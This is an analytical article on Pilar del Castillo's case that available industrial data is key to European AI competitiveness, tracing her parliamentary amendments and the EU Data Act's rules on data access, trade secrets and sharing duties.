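# Pilar del Castillo on data as the foundation of European AI competitiveness

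## Who Pilar del Castillo is and what the argument says

Pilar del Castillo is a Spanish politician who has sat in the European Parliament since 2004 and who led its work on the Data Act, the European Union's 2023 law on access to data from connected machines. She belongs to Spain's centre-right People's Party and to the European People's Party Group (EPP Group), the largest political group in the Parliament. She argues that artificial intelligence depends on the availability of data, that Europe's best unused data is industrial, and that legislation can open access to it and so make Europe more competitive.

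Industrial data comes from machines, factories, vehicles, farms and other business equipment, and most of it is non-personal. Data is available, as the term is used here, when those who could use it can find it, lawfully obtain it and process it. A factory's sensor logs, for example, can exist for years without being available to anyone outside the company.

### Career and offices

Del Castillo is a professor of political science who specialised in political parties and electoral behaviour. According to her official EPP Group biography, *Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA*, she ran Spain's Centre for Sociological Research from 1996 to 2000 and then served as Minister of Education, Culture and Sport until 2004.

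She sits on Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE). Before the Data Act, she had many times been a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position on a file. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* lists the European Electronic Communications Code, the Telecoms Single Market Regulation and a report on cloud computing, among others. Most of these files dealt with the networks and services that carry data, rather than with data itself as the Data Act does.

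Del Castillo used to chair the European Internet Forum, where members of Parliament discuss digital policy with companies and other interested parties, and older bylines give her that title. She stepped down on 1 October 2024 after 15 years, according to the forum's *Welcome Reception for the new European Parliament* (2024), and the Estonian member Marina Kaljurand took over. Del Castillo remains a member.

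### The argument as three claims

Del Castillo made the argument briefly on 14 March 2023, when Parliament debated the Data Act. The transcript is the European Parliament's *Duomenų aktas (diskusijos)* (2023), the Lithuanian-language page for the debate. She said the development of AI, along with cloud, big data and quantum technology, is "inextricably linked to the availability of data". She cited a figure from the European Commission, the EU's executive, that 80% of industrial data is underused, and said the Data Act could be a "game changer" if it gave easy access to that data. Her January 2025 op-ed, *Three Pillars for Europe's Tech Competitiveness*, repeats the claim about AI's link to data in almost the same words, adding "and in particular, industrial data".

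The argument contains three separate claims:

- AI cannot be developed without available data.
- Europe's strongest unused stock of data is industrial data.
- The obstacle to using this stock is access, which law can open.

Del Castillo argues that AI systems of the kind now in use cannot exist without data. A country with plenty of data may still lack good AI, because developers also need computing power, skilled staff, money and customers. Del Castillo accepts this, and devotes most of her 2025 op-ed to innovation, infrastructure and skills before turning to data near the end.

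The claim about industrial data rests on a view that the European Commission set out in February 2020 in *A European strategy for data*. The Commission wrote that a few large technology companies held much of the world's data, but that a large part of future data would come from industry, public services and connected objects, where the EU is strong. In her speech, del Castillo called Europe's position in manufacturing outstanding despite a falling share of world exports. That position is good evidence that Europe has many machines, but weaker evidence that their data is worth much to an AI developer. The 80% figure does not establish the data's value either, since an unused record may be valuable or may be a temperature reading that stays the same all day.

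The claim about access has an economic basis. Data costs almost nothing to copy, and many companies can use the same data at once. If only one company can reach it, others may miss the chance to use it, although the company that holds it may lose business if a competitor gets a copy. In *The data act*, an op-ed she wrote as rapporteur, del Castillo treated it as fundamental that users must be able to access and share the data their connected products generate. She added that the difficulty was doing this without creating considerable new costs and legal uncertainty, so she did not assume that every law on access would help.

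Her usual example is a farmer. In the EPP Group's *New rules a "game-changer" for data economy* (2023), she said that a farmer with access to data from a tractor or irrigation system would have more ways to innovate in managing resources. This farmer may benefit without using any AI, so the case for access does not depend on the case about AI.

The three claims are independent of one another. AI may depend on data even if Europe's most useful data is health records or public-sector data. Industrial data may be the most useful, but manufacturers may already be using the valuable part of it, in which case new access rights would add little. A law may also succeed in opening access to data that AI developers do not need.

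### How data limits an AI system

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from examples. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit the examples closely enough. A pattern that appears only once or twice in the examples has little effect on the model.

More data does not always solve this. At the launch of the data strategy, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2020), said in *Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy* that "the more data we have, the smarter our algorithms" and called this a very simple equation. But she also gave the example of a diagnostic tool that learns mainly from data on men and so will not be fit for treating women. Adding more records from men would hardly improve that tool.

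Data matters again when developers adapt a model to a task. They often start with a model that someone else has trained and continue its training on a smaller set of examples, a step called fine-tuning. For example, a general image model can learn to spot scratches on one type of car door if the factory has photographs and someone has marked the scratches in them. The developers must also set aside some photographs to test the model.

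Finally, a finished model needs data whenever it is used. A program that predicts pump failures has to receive the pump's current pressure and temperature. If only the manufacturer can read those measurements, an independent repair firm cannot use the program, however good it is.

How much industrial data matters depends on the type of AI. Developers train general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, largely on text and computer code, much of it from the public web. Sensor logs from European factories add little to that training, and opening them would not by itself give Europe a leading chatbot. The logs become useful later, for example when a company wants the model to answer questions about its own equipment. Del Castillo's argument is strongest for models with one industrial job, such as predicting when a bearing will wear out, because developers train them on machine records.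 The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) opens with the broader claim that the EU "cannot build strong AI models" without large volumes of high-quality data. This is true of both types of model, although they need different data.

### An illustrative example: predicting machine failures

A hypothetical factory has a large press that breaks down three times a year, and the owner wants a model that gives a warning one day ahead. After a year, the factory has three records of what the sensors showed before a breakdown, and each breakdown may have had a different cause. If the engineers train the model on all three records, they have none left for testing.

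Suppose instead that they buy a ready-made model, test it on the three breakdowns and find that it would have caught two. The measured success rate is 67%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%, so the owner has learned almost nothing about whether the model works.

Now suppose 200 factories that use the same type of press combine their records. In a single year they have 600 breakdowns, which one factory would need 200 years to collect. Engineers can train a model on 450 of them and keep 150 for testing. If the model catches 100 of the 150, the success rate is again 67%, but the interval now runs from about 59% to 74%. That is precise enough for an owner to decide whether the warnings are worth paying for. The engineers also need records of normal running to count false alarms, but every factory has plenty of those. Breakdown records are scarce and make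 up a tiny part of the total volume.

This works only if the records are comparable. If the 200 factories own 20 different models of press, there are on average only 30 breakdowns per model. If one factory logs a "stoppage" where another logs a "bearing failure", someone has to sort the records first. The Commission reported in its 2020 strategy that there were significant difficulties in combining data from different sources, even within one sector.

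It also matters who holds the records. A modern press is often a connected product, a device that records data about its use or surroundings and can transmit it. Its manufacturer may already receive the readings from all 200 machines. In the terms of the European Commission's *Data Act explained*, the manufacturer is the data holder and each factory is a user. In this case the pooled data already exists, and the manufacturer can train the model and sell it, but the factories and independent repair firms lack access to the data. Giving them access may bring cheaper maintenance through competition. That is a real benefit, but a different one from making it possible to build a model that nobody could build before.

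### The European data strategy and related laws

Data pools were part of the European data strategy from the start. The Commission published the strategy in February 2020, together with a white paper on AI. It wanted to create a single European market for data and to make the EU's share of the data economy at least match its economic weight by 2030. It planned common data spaces for sectors such as manufacturing, agriculture, health and mobility, where organisations could exchange data under shared rules.

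Companies that contribute to a pool would get something back, such as other contributors' data, the results of analysis, maintenance predictions or licence fees. In a distributed pool, they would not have to hand over their records, because the analysis software runs where each company keeps its data.

Del Castillo's best-known phrase also comes from this document. She has often promised access to "an almost infinite amount" of high-quality industrial data. The Commission used these words in 2020 to describe what it hoped businesses would have by 2030, and nobody had measured such an amount.

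The Commission also listed the reasons why companies were not sharing data on a sufficient scale:

- they had little economic incentive and feared losing a competitive edge;
- they did not trust each other to respect contracts, and feared that third parties would misappropriate the data;
- some had much more bargaining power than others;
- nobody was sure who could do what with data that several parties had helped to create.

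Legislation can clarify rights and limit unfair contract terms. It has less effect on a company's fear of helping a competitor, and a duty to share data may increase that fear.

The Data Governance Act deals mainly with trust. Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2022, and it has applied since September 2023, according to the European Parliament's *European strategy for data*. It sets conditions for data intermediaries, neutral services that connect those who hold data with those who want it. It leaves sharing between companies voluntary, so the manufacturer of the press could still refuse to share its records. The Data Act removes part of that choice by giving users a right to the data from their connected products.

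The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their level of risk. It bans a few practices and places heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as many that employers use in recruitment. Systems such as chatbots have lighter transparency duties, and most others face few specific obligations. General-purpose models have their own rules. Von der Leyen described the basic idea in 2020, when she compared high-risk AI with cars, cosmetics and toys, which need testing and certification before they enter the market. The Act also sets quality standards for the data used to train high-risk systems.

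### How the EU makes a law

The Commission proposes a law. Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, must then agree on a single text. In Parliament, the proposal goes to a committee, which appoints a rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts changes to the proposal and negotiates them with "shadow rapporteurs" from the other political groups. Other committees may give opinions, as the three covering civil liberties, legal affairs and the internal market did on the Data Act.

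ITRE approved del Castillo's report on 9 February 2023 with 59 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Pilar del Castillo Vera's report on 'Data Act' adopted in European Parliament*. The full Parliament followed on 14 March with 500 votes in favour, 23 against and 110 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament adopts its position for future inter-institutional negotiations on Data Act*. This second vote set Parliament's negotiating position but did not create a law. Immediately afterwards, del Castillo asked for the file to go back to committee, the formal step that opens talks with the Council.

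These talks are called trilogues because they involve negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team. EU Reporter (2023) reported that the first trilogue was expected on 29 March, a day after the member states were due to agree their own position. Parliament and the Council must each approve any compromise the negotiators reach. A rapporteur therefore has considerable influence over a law but cannot dictate it, and the final text may differ from what she asked for in speeches and op-eds.

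Parliament can also adopt an own-initiative report, a non-binding resolution that usually sets out its views or asks the Commission to act. Members submit amendments to these reports, and the amendments show what a member wanted before there was any proposal to negotiate.

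## Amendments on AI and the European data strategy, 2018 to early 2022

In late 2018, more than four years before her speech on the Data Act, del Castillo signed amendments linking data with AI. Parliament was then preparing a resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics, which it adopted in February 2019. Parltrack's *66 Amendments of Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA related to 2018/2088(INI)* lists the changes she supported in ITRE.

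Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, can omit other members who signed the same amendment from its lists. Where an amendment rewrites a paragraph, the site also runs the old and new wording together, so only entries marked "new" consist entirely of text that del Castillo and any co-signatories proposed.

The sentence closest to her later argument is in a rewritten paragraph: "the availability of quality data is essential for real competitiveness in the AI industry". Those words may already have been in the draft. The new entries are firmer evidence. In them, del Castillo supported these points:

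- An AI system depends on the quality of its training data, and outdated, incomplete or incorrect data can lead to poor predictions and discrimination (amendment 162).
- Text and data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections, gives start-ups and small companies enough data to train algorithms (38).
- AI for European users often needs local data, especially for language processing, so member states should encourage the availability of public-sector and privately held data (169).
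- Sharing data across borders brings economies of scale (176).

Industrial data has no special place here. Another new entry, on simpler data collection for research, lists industry as one of seven fields, alongside medicine, finance and others. Text and data mining also raises a different legal problem from machine data, because its main obstacle is copyright, whereas a factory that wants readings from its press has to get them from the manufacturer. In 2018 del Castillo already held that AI needs data, but she had not yet singled out industrial data as Europe's best stock of data.

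She returned to the subject on 21 December 2020, when ITRE was preparing an opinion on AI and the digital single market. In the new entries of Parltrack's *26 Amendments of Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA related to 2020/2216(INI)*, she supported better access to data for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). These companies were at a disadvantage against "gatekeeper" platforms, the large online services on which other businesses depend. As a remedy, she proposed data sharing on a "predominantly voluntary basis", with incentives. In another new entry, she described investment in high-performance computing as crucial for AI.

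A rewritten paragraph in the same list appears to replace "big data" with "high quality training data" as the key to developing AI. It also contains a demand for "less regulatory interference" in the use of data. Del Castillo had signed an amendment in a different file with the same phrase less than six weeks earlier.

### Amendments to the data strategy resolution

That file was Parliament's response to the European data strategy. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish Social Democrat, wrote the draft as rapporteur. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member, negotiated for the EPP Group.

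Del Castillo's amendments date from 12 November 2020, and Parltrack's *42 Amendments of Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA related to 2020/2217(INI)* gives the English wording. The official list, the European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2020), prints the draft and each amendment side by side and names every signatory. All the EPP amendments discussed below list Maydell first and have between 10 and 13 signatories, including del Castillo. These amendments are therefore good evidence that she shared her group's positions, but not that she drafted the text herself.

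In amendment 201, which is new text, the signatories called competitive access to data of the utmost importance for AI. They asked for businesses and researchers to have "greater freedom to use data, with less regulatory interference", especially where the AI application did not entail high risks. The word "especially" means they did not limit the request to low-risk applications. They also did not distinguish between personal and industrial data.

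In 2020 the EPP members saw regulation as one of the obstacles to AI. Del Castillo's later case for the Data Act concerns a different obstacle, lack of access to data, which requires more law to remove. Lighter rules help a company that already has data but faces legal limits on using it, but they do not help a repair firm when the manufacturer will not share its sensor logs.

**Risk by application.** In Amendment 203, also new, the signatories wanted to distinguish high-risk from low-risk AI by how an application uses data rather than by its sector. A hospital, for example, may use one system to read scans and another to plan cleaning rounds. A rule for the whole health sector would burden both, although a mistake in the cleaning plan does little harm.

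In amendment 24, the EPP members described national and local government data as a resource for developing AI systems and making industry more competitive. This was the closest they came to naming a particular stock of data for AI. In amendment 200, by contrast, six Socialist members, including Kumpula-Natri, clearly called for the future data act to take full advantage of unused industrial data.

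Kumpula-Natri's draft had one short sentence encouraging the Commission to facilitate voluntary data sharing. In amendment 205, the EPP members added reasons for companies to take part, such as fair compensation, tax incentives and public recognition. They also asked for standard agreements, protection of intellectual property and rules against free-riding. They wanted compulsory schemes to be "on a case by case basis and limited in time and scope".

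Compensation gives companies the economic incentive to share data that the Commission had found lacking. It works only if the data is worth more to the buyer than keeping it secret is worth to the holder. Suppose a manufacturer earns €2 million a year from maintenance contracts because no other firm can read its machines' data. If independent repair firms can pay at most €500,000 for access, the manufacturer will refuse, even if customers would gain from the competition.

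In the next paragraph of the draft, Kumpula-Natri had written that access should be compulsory in specific circumstances, such as systematic imbalances between businesses. Two members of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) proposed deleting the paragraph. The EPP members proposed no change to it, so they preferred voluntary sharing without ruling out compulsion. Del Castillo's later support for a general sharing duty in the Data Act was a large change from this position, but not a complete reversal.

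The draft also contained an early form of the Data Act's central idea. Kumpula-Natri asked the Commission to examine the rights of those involved in generating data to access it. The EPP members added only that the Commission should also examine these parties' obligations.

**Openness to other countries.** Three amendments concerned the world outside the EU:

- In amendment 63 the draft already welcomed the data strategy as a prerequisite for the viability of European industries and "nascent AI". The EPP members added a warning against protectionism and asked for non-EU parties to have access to European data spaces if they complied strictly with EU rules.
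- Amendment 70 was new. It described the free flow of data across borders as critical to the data economy.
- In amendment 360 the draft already supported data flows with third countries, subject to privacy and security, and opposed unjustified requirements to keep data in one place. The EPP members stressed the importance of these flows for growth and asked for easier exchanges with strategically important countries.

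Others wanted the opposite, including members of the Left group, who welcomed the idea that European data should stay in Europe. The EPP position gives European companies larger markets and more data. It also means that American or Asian developers could train models on European data, so opening the data would not in itself give Europe a lead over them.

Amendment 273 contains a sentence about how the success of data and AI depends on fibre, 5G, high-performance computing and other technology. The official list shows that this sentence was Kumpula-Natri's. The EPP members added only a reference to EU funding programmes and money for quantum computing. They did ask for more computing capacity in amendment 74, and del Castillo had supported similar points in 2018. She was therefore treating data as one of several conditions for AI well before her 2025 op-ed.

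### What Parliament adopted in March 2021

The European Parliament adopted the resolution on 25 March 2021 by 602 votes to 8, with 78 abstentions, according to Parltrack. The table compares the EPP amendments with the adopted text.

| EPP proposal, November 2020 | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| Public-sector data as a resource for AI (24) | Kept it almost word for word |
| Access to data as vital for AI (201) | Kept it, with a reference to non-personal data |
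| Less regulatory interference (201) | Left it out |
| Separate high- and low-risk AI by application (203) | Left it out |
| Incentives for voluntary sharing (205) | Kept most of them, but not tax incentives |
| Limits on compulsory sharing (205) | Kept limits on scope and time only for sharing with public authorities |
| Access does not preclude privacy (212) | Kept the statement, but not the list of techniques |
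| Openness and cross-border flows (63, 70, 360) | Kept most of it, without the warning against protectionism |
| EU funding programmes (273) | Kept the support in a different paragraph |

The paragraph on AI and data opens with a passage on "competitive access to data" that matches the EPP's amendment 201. The rest closely follows amendment 71 from the liberal Renew group, whose members had written that AI relies on better and more available data to train algorithms. Neither amendment specified what kind of data, but in the final version the aim is to create "non-personal data sets". That wording suits industrial data well but allows much less of the wider freedom the EPP had requested.

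Parliament stayed closer to Kumpula-Natri's draft on compulsory sharing. It said that access to data between businesses should be compulsory where there are systematic imbalances, and that players of all sizes should have fair access. Its paragraph on this did not include the EPP's case-by-case limits.

The link between data and AI caused little disagreement in the debate that day. Kumpula-Natri said AI relies on "high quality and increased data availability", according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Verbatim report of proceedings of 25 March 2021* (2024). The European Parliament's *O Strategie europeană privind datele* (2021) records similar points from members of several other groups in the second part of the debate. Andrus Ansip of Renew argued that Europe could not compete with China and the United States without a common pool of data.

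Some speakers doubted that more data would be enough. Alexandra Geese of the Greens said that European companies lacked the top expertise to process big data. Henna Virkkunen, one of the EPP members who had signed the amendments with del Castillo, wanted better ways for SMEs to use data they already owned and produced.

### The privacy objection and the reply

The sharper disagreement was about personal data. Two principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the subject, conflict with greater freedom to use data. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for a specified purpose and forbids reuse that is incompatible with that purpose. Under data minimisation, the organisation may process only the data the purpose requires. AI developers often want a large set of records that someone else collected for a different reason.

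Parltrack's *39 Amendments of Damian BOESELAGER related to 2020/2217(INI)* shows that Boeselager, of the Greens, wanted the resolution to mention the enforcement of both principles and to state that privacy "should remain a priority". Parliament included both points. In the debate, Marina Kaljurand, speaking for the civil liberties committee, warned against losing sight of the individual among the data and said that full compliance with the GDPR had to remain the cornerstone of the strategy.

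This objection applies even to low-risk AI. A bad suggestion from a parking app can do little harm, but the app's developer may need detailed records of where people drive, and a leak of those records could reveal a visit to a clinic. The EPP members had judged risk by what the AI application does, while much of the risk to privacy comes from collecting and sharing the data.

Their reply was amendment 212, which is new text. They wrote that access to data "does not preclude privacy" and asked the Commission to promote five techniques:

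- **Differential privacy** adds random noise to results, so that one person's record has little effect on them. In the standard definition, a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that is about 11%.
- **Homomorphic encryption** allows a computer to make calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.
- **Federated machine learning** trains a model where each organisation keeps its data, and only the updates to the model leave the site.
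- **Pseudonymisation** replaces names and other identifiers with codes, which someone with the key can reverse.
- **Generalisation** replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age of 43 with "40 to 49".

These techniques reduce the conflict but do not end it. Pseudonymised data is still personal data under the GDPR. Adding noise reduces accuracy, especially for rare cases, and updates from federated learning can reveal something about the underlying records. None of the five techniques gives people a say in what a developer uses their data for. Parliament accepted that access and privacy are compatible but warned against relying on anonymisation, because full anonymisation is "practically impossible to achieve in certain cases".

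The EPP had a stronger argument about mixed data. Virkkunen pointed out that industrial and personal data are often connected, and that even a small amount of personal data brings the whole set under the stricter rules. The engine log of a delivery van, for example, may show when a particular driver was working. Parliament acknowledged in the resolution that separating the two can be difficult and costly, and that much data goes unused as a result. It asked for more guidance on processing mixed data lawfully rather than for lighter rules.

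Members also disagreed about whether Europe could succeed in the digital race without personal data. Axel Voss, an EPP member speaking for the legal affairs committee, criticised colleagues who thought it could, and said Europe risked remaining a "data colony" of the United States or China. Kaljurand, by contrast, emphasised the benefits of "non-personal and irreversibly anonymised data" in the S&D Group's *We have a Data Strategy that works for the people, say S&Ds*. Didier Reynders replied for the Commission that the GDPR "frames innovation, but does not preclude it". Del Castillo's case for industrial data avoids much of this dispute because most of that data is non-personal, but the problem of datasets that mix personal and non-personal data remains.

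### Amendments to the AI Act, March 2022

By 31 March 2022, ITRE was working on its opinion on the AI Act. Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes two changes to Article 10, which covers data for high-risk systems.

The Commission had proposed that training, validation and testing data be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. In amendment 418, del Castillo supported a softer duty that would apply "when technically feasible and necessary to avoid harm" and require companies to set up reasonable procedures to reduce errors and gaps. The duty would apply to a system's users as well as its providers.

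The practical reason for this change is that a set of several hundred breakdown records from different factories will almost certainly contain a few wrong dates or causes, which nobody may be able to correct years later. A strict ban on errors would make the whole set unusable for a high-risk system, even if the mistakes hardly affected the model. But "reasonable" and "technically feasible" leave much to the company's judgement. In 2018 del Castillo had supported a warning that incomplete or incorrect data could lead to discrimination, and a softer duty makes such discrimination harder to prevent.

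The Commission wanted providers to examine their data for possible biases. Del Castillo supported Amendment 414, which limited this to biases likely to affect people's physical health and safety or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers would then not have to investigate every statistical imbalance, such as having more sensor records from night shifts than from day shifts.

Another amendment, 493, would give a company the provider's obligations if it trained an existing AI system for a listed high-risk use that the original developer had not designed it for. This would put responsibility on the company that chooses the final training data.

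The final Act is close to both changes to Article 10. Data sets must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", and providers must look for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. The inclusion of fundamental rights makes the duty wider than del Castillo's version. Neither requirement applies to many industrial models. For example, a program that predicts when a bearing will wear out is normally outside the high-risk category, unless it also serves as a safety component of the machine.

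## The Data Act, 2022 to 2023: opening industrial data and setting its limits

The Commission proposed the Data Act on 23 February 2022, five weeks before ITRE's members tabled their amendments to the AI Act. As rapporteur, del Castillo had to settle which data a manufacturer must hand over, who may receive it and when the manufacturer may refuse, questions the data strategy resolution had left open.

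### The case del Castillo made

In her plenary speech of 14 March 2023, del Castillo linked AI to data and presented the Data Act as a response to the United States, which she said had more dynamic industrial investment and new subsidies under its Inflation Reduction Act. She summed up the Data Act to members as "competitiveness and innovation".

Most of del Castillo's other statements on the law do not mention AI. It is absent from the op-ed she wrote as rapporteur, the party statement of February 2023 and the EPP Group's *Negotiation breakthrough on game-changing data law* (2023), where she said that data on industrial equipment would help factories, farms and construction companies improve production lines and supply chains. The European Parliament's *Data Act*, a press release on the March vote, gave AI more prominence, singling it out among the new services the law would support, because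 training algorithms takes huge amounts of data. Del Castillo argued mainly that the law would make industry more efficient, and treated AI as one of several technologies that would benefit.

### Where the 80% and €270 billion come from

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) cites only von der Leyen's 2020 State of the Union speech for the 80% figure. In that speech she said that "80% of industrial data is still collected and never used". The Commission cites no survey and does not explain how anyone measured unused data. Del Castillo used the word "underused", which is weaker than "never used" and easier to defend. The figure is best read as a political estimate that a lot of data goes to waste.

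The €270 billion has a firmer basis, but it is a forecast. The European Commission's *European data strategy* describes it as additional GDP by 2028. Two calculations from 2022 give roughly that amount:

- The impact assessment has a table of yearly benefits in 2028, with €196.7 billion from higher efficiency and productivity and €68.1 billion from cheaper switching between repair and other service providers. These add up to €264.8 billion, although the table's total is €271 billion. The column for a stricter version of the law has the same gap of €6.2 billion, which suggests a missing item rather than a slip in the addition.
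- The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) forecasts that GDP would be 1.98 percentage points higher by 2028. That comes to €270 billion if GDP is about €13.6 trillion, close to the size of the EU economy in 2020.

The Commission's internal quality control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first draft of the work behind these numbers in October 2021, partly because the draft compared the law's effects with two different baselines and did not make its assumptions clear (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2022). The board accepted a revised draft with reservations and still wanted a better explanation of how the two baselines related to each other.

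The estimate is broadly in line with the OECD's earlier one, which put the gains from data access and sharing at 1% to 2.5% of GDP. But the Commission made its estimate for its own proposal, before Parliament and the Council changed the exceptions. The estimate also includes no separate figure for AI.

Estimates of the cost differed widely. Extrapolating from the market for fitness trackers, the European Commission expected manufacturers to pay €410 million once and €88 million a year. Companies interviewed for the study gave figures that could add up to €5.8 billion a year, which the Commission considered far too high. Even that amount is small compared with the forecast benefits, so the economic case depends mostly on whether those benefits materialise.

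### How data reaches an AI developer

Suppose a farmer has a connected tractor and irrigation system, and a small company wants to train a model that predicts how much water each field needs. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), the data would reach the company in five steps:

1. Before the sale, the seller tells the farmer what data the machines can generate and how to access it.
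2. The farmer reads the data directly from the machine or requests it from the data holder. The data holder must supply it free of charge, without undue delay and in the same quality as it has itself.
3. The farmer gives the data to the AI company or asks the data holder to send it there.
4. If the data holder sends it, the two companies agree on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The data holder can usually charge its costs plus a margin, but an independent SME pays only the cost of making the data available.
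5. The AI company uses the data only for the purposes it has agreed with the farmer and deletes it when it no longer needs it for them. For non-personal data, they can agree on a longer period.

The farmer's agreement must therefore cover training. If the company wants to keep the records and retrain the model next year, the agreement should cover that too.

This process opens data one user at a time, but a useful model may need records from hundreds of farms. If one farmer in ten agrees, a company that needs 200 farms has to approach 2,000. The regulation envisages data intermediaries combining access from many users for machine learning, as long as each user remains in control. This can produce large training sets only if users have a reason to take part.

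The Act also requires a manufacturer to have a contract with the user before using non-personal data from the machine, including to train its own models. The manufacturer cannot sell that data to others except to fulfil the contract.

Products from most micro and small manufacturers are exempt from these sharing duties.

### Raw data, prepared data and inferred results

In the op-ed, del Castillo wrote that the first question was which data the law should cover. Her answer was raw data and prepared data, but not the insights a company derives from them. The final law follows the same division. Her farmer's machines might produce the following:

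| Type | Irrigation system | Tractor | Must the data holder share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Electrical signal from a moisture sensor | Pulses from a wheel sensor | Yes, if readily available |
| Prepared data | Soil moisture of 18% in field 3 at 06:00 | Speed of 8 km/h at 06:00 | Yes, if readily available |
| Inferred results | Advice to water field 3 for 40 minutes | Prediction that the clutch will fail in May | No, unless the user and data holder agree otherwise |

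Mangin reported in *Pilar del Castillo gives update on data* that del Castillo defended the exclusion of inferred results in committee on 26 October 2022 as a way to preserve business secrecy. The regulation adds that such results come from further investment, particularly in proprietary algorithms. Without the exclusion, a competitor could collect the manufacturer's watering advice from many farmers and train a model to imitate it, without paying for the research.

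Most AI developers can work without another company's conclusions if they have the measurements. The exclusion matters more when they need labels, the correct answers a model learns from. The Act covers data that indicates a malfunction. It probably doesn't cover a diagnosis by the manufacturer's own algorithm that a worn seal caused the malfunction, so the developer would have to establish the cause separately.

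The boundary is also unclear in places. The regulation lists position and speed as examples of data to share, but excludes results that proprietary, complex algorithms infer from several sensors. A modern tractor may calculate its position from both satellite signals and motion sensors, so the text could support either the farmer's claim to the data or the manufacturer's refusal to share it. Car (2025), writing for Parliament's research service, reported continuing concerns about the clarity of some definitions.

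A manufacturer can also limit the available data by how it designs the product. The duty does not cover data that the product is not designed to store or transmit outside the component that generates it. A vibration sensor might take thousands of measurements a second but send on only an hourly average. A developer could then get only the average, even if the discarded measurements would have been the best sign of a failing bearing. This makes del Castillo's "almost infinite amount" of industrial data look optimistic.

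The law also does not guarantee that data will be ready for training. Data holders must include the metadata needed to interpret the records, such as timestamps, but they do not have to invest substantially in cleaning the data.

### Trade secrets and the "data suppression act"

Most business associations that answered the Commission's consultation urged caution about compulsory data access, arguing that it could weaken companies' incentive to invest in generating data. Large manufacturers generally agreed, but farmers, insurers and repair firms wanted binding rules. Del Castillo responded to industry in the EPP Group's statement of February 2023, saying that liability and transparency provisions had to ensure respect for trade secrets and intellectual property.

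Under the final law, a trade secret does not normally justify a refusal. The data holder has three options, depending on the circumstances:

- **Confidentiality measures.** It identifies the secret data and agrees on protection with the recipient, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict access rules.
- **Withholding or suspension.** It can stop sharing the secret data if they cannot agree on measures or the recipient fails to follow them.
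- **Refusal.** In exceptional circumstances, it can refuse a specific request if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the measures.

A data holder that withholds data or refuses a request must give written reasons and notify the national authority. The user can complain to that authority, go to court or agree to use a dispute settlement body, which has 90 days to decide. An AI developer that combines data from ten manufacturers may need ten confidentiality agreements, and a dispute with one manufacturer could leave a gap in its training data.

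Boeselager, who supported the law, thought Parliament's version went too far in protecting manufacturers. In the March debate he praised it for putting the user at the centre, but said it gave data holders "a million excuses" not to share, including trade secrets, security settings, non-compete provisions and complex algorithms. He warned that the law could become a "data suppression act". Elena Kountoura of the Left also feared that companies would misuse trade secrets to undermine users' rights. Geert Bourgeois of the ECR instead wanted more legal certainty for companies and better protection of their secrets.

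Del Castillo did not answer any of them directly. In her closing speech, recorded by the European Parliament, she said she had taken note of everything members said and asked for a strong negotiating mandate. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that the law had to protect commercially sensitive data without creating artificial barriers to access.

The final text meets part of Boeselager's objection, because the data holder has to justify each refusal. But the data holder still decides first, and a start-up may not be able to afford a long dispute. The Commission's forecasts give some support to a limited law. The Commission estimated that a stricter version, with wider access and detailed technical requirements, would bring efficiency gains of €131.2 billion a year instead of €196.7 billion, because companies would invest less in collecting data. That estimate depends on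 how much a duty to share would reduce investment, which nobody could observe before the law applied.

### Competing products, large platforms and public bodies

A recipient cannot use the data to develop a connected product that competes with the one it came from. For example, a rival manufacturer may not use the farmer's data to design a tractor for the same market. An AI company may use the data to offer maintenance predictions or watering advice, even if the manufacturer offers a competing service. The company could probably also sell steering software as a service for the farmer's existing tractor, but the ban could apply if a rival built the same software into a new tractor.

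Companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, cannot receive data through the user's new right. An AI start-up may still train its model on a gatekeeper's cloud service, and a gatekeeper can still obtain data through a voluntary agreement with the data holder. The exclusion depends on gatekeeper status, so it does not cover every large AI developer. According to the European Commission, data holders also do not have to share data with third parties outside the EU. This favours European developers more than the openness to other countries that the EPP members requested in 2020 would have.

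The Data Act lets public authorities require companies to provide data when the authorities have an exceptional need for it, such as during a flood or a pandemic. Del Castillo's example was anonymised location data from mobile networks, which helped track the spread of Covid-19. Outside emergencies, authorities can request only non-personal data, and only for a specific public task after trying other ways to get it. They may share the data with non-profit or public-interest researchers for compatible purposes but cannot release it for general reuse, so this part of the law does little to help commercial AI training.

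### From voluntary to compulsory sharing

In 2020 del Castillo supported amendment 205, which would have limited compulsory data sharing to individual cases. The Data Act imposes a general duty to share data across all sectors, with no end date.

Del Castillo did not explain her change of position in her op-ed or in either of her speeches on 14 March, so the reason is unclear. The 2020 amendment was a joint text, and a rapporteur has to work from the Commission's proposal and find a majority. The Commission had also found no evidence that its 2018 guidelines or agriculture's code of conduct had significantly increased data sharing. This may have influenced her, but she did not cite it.

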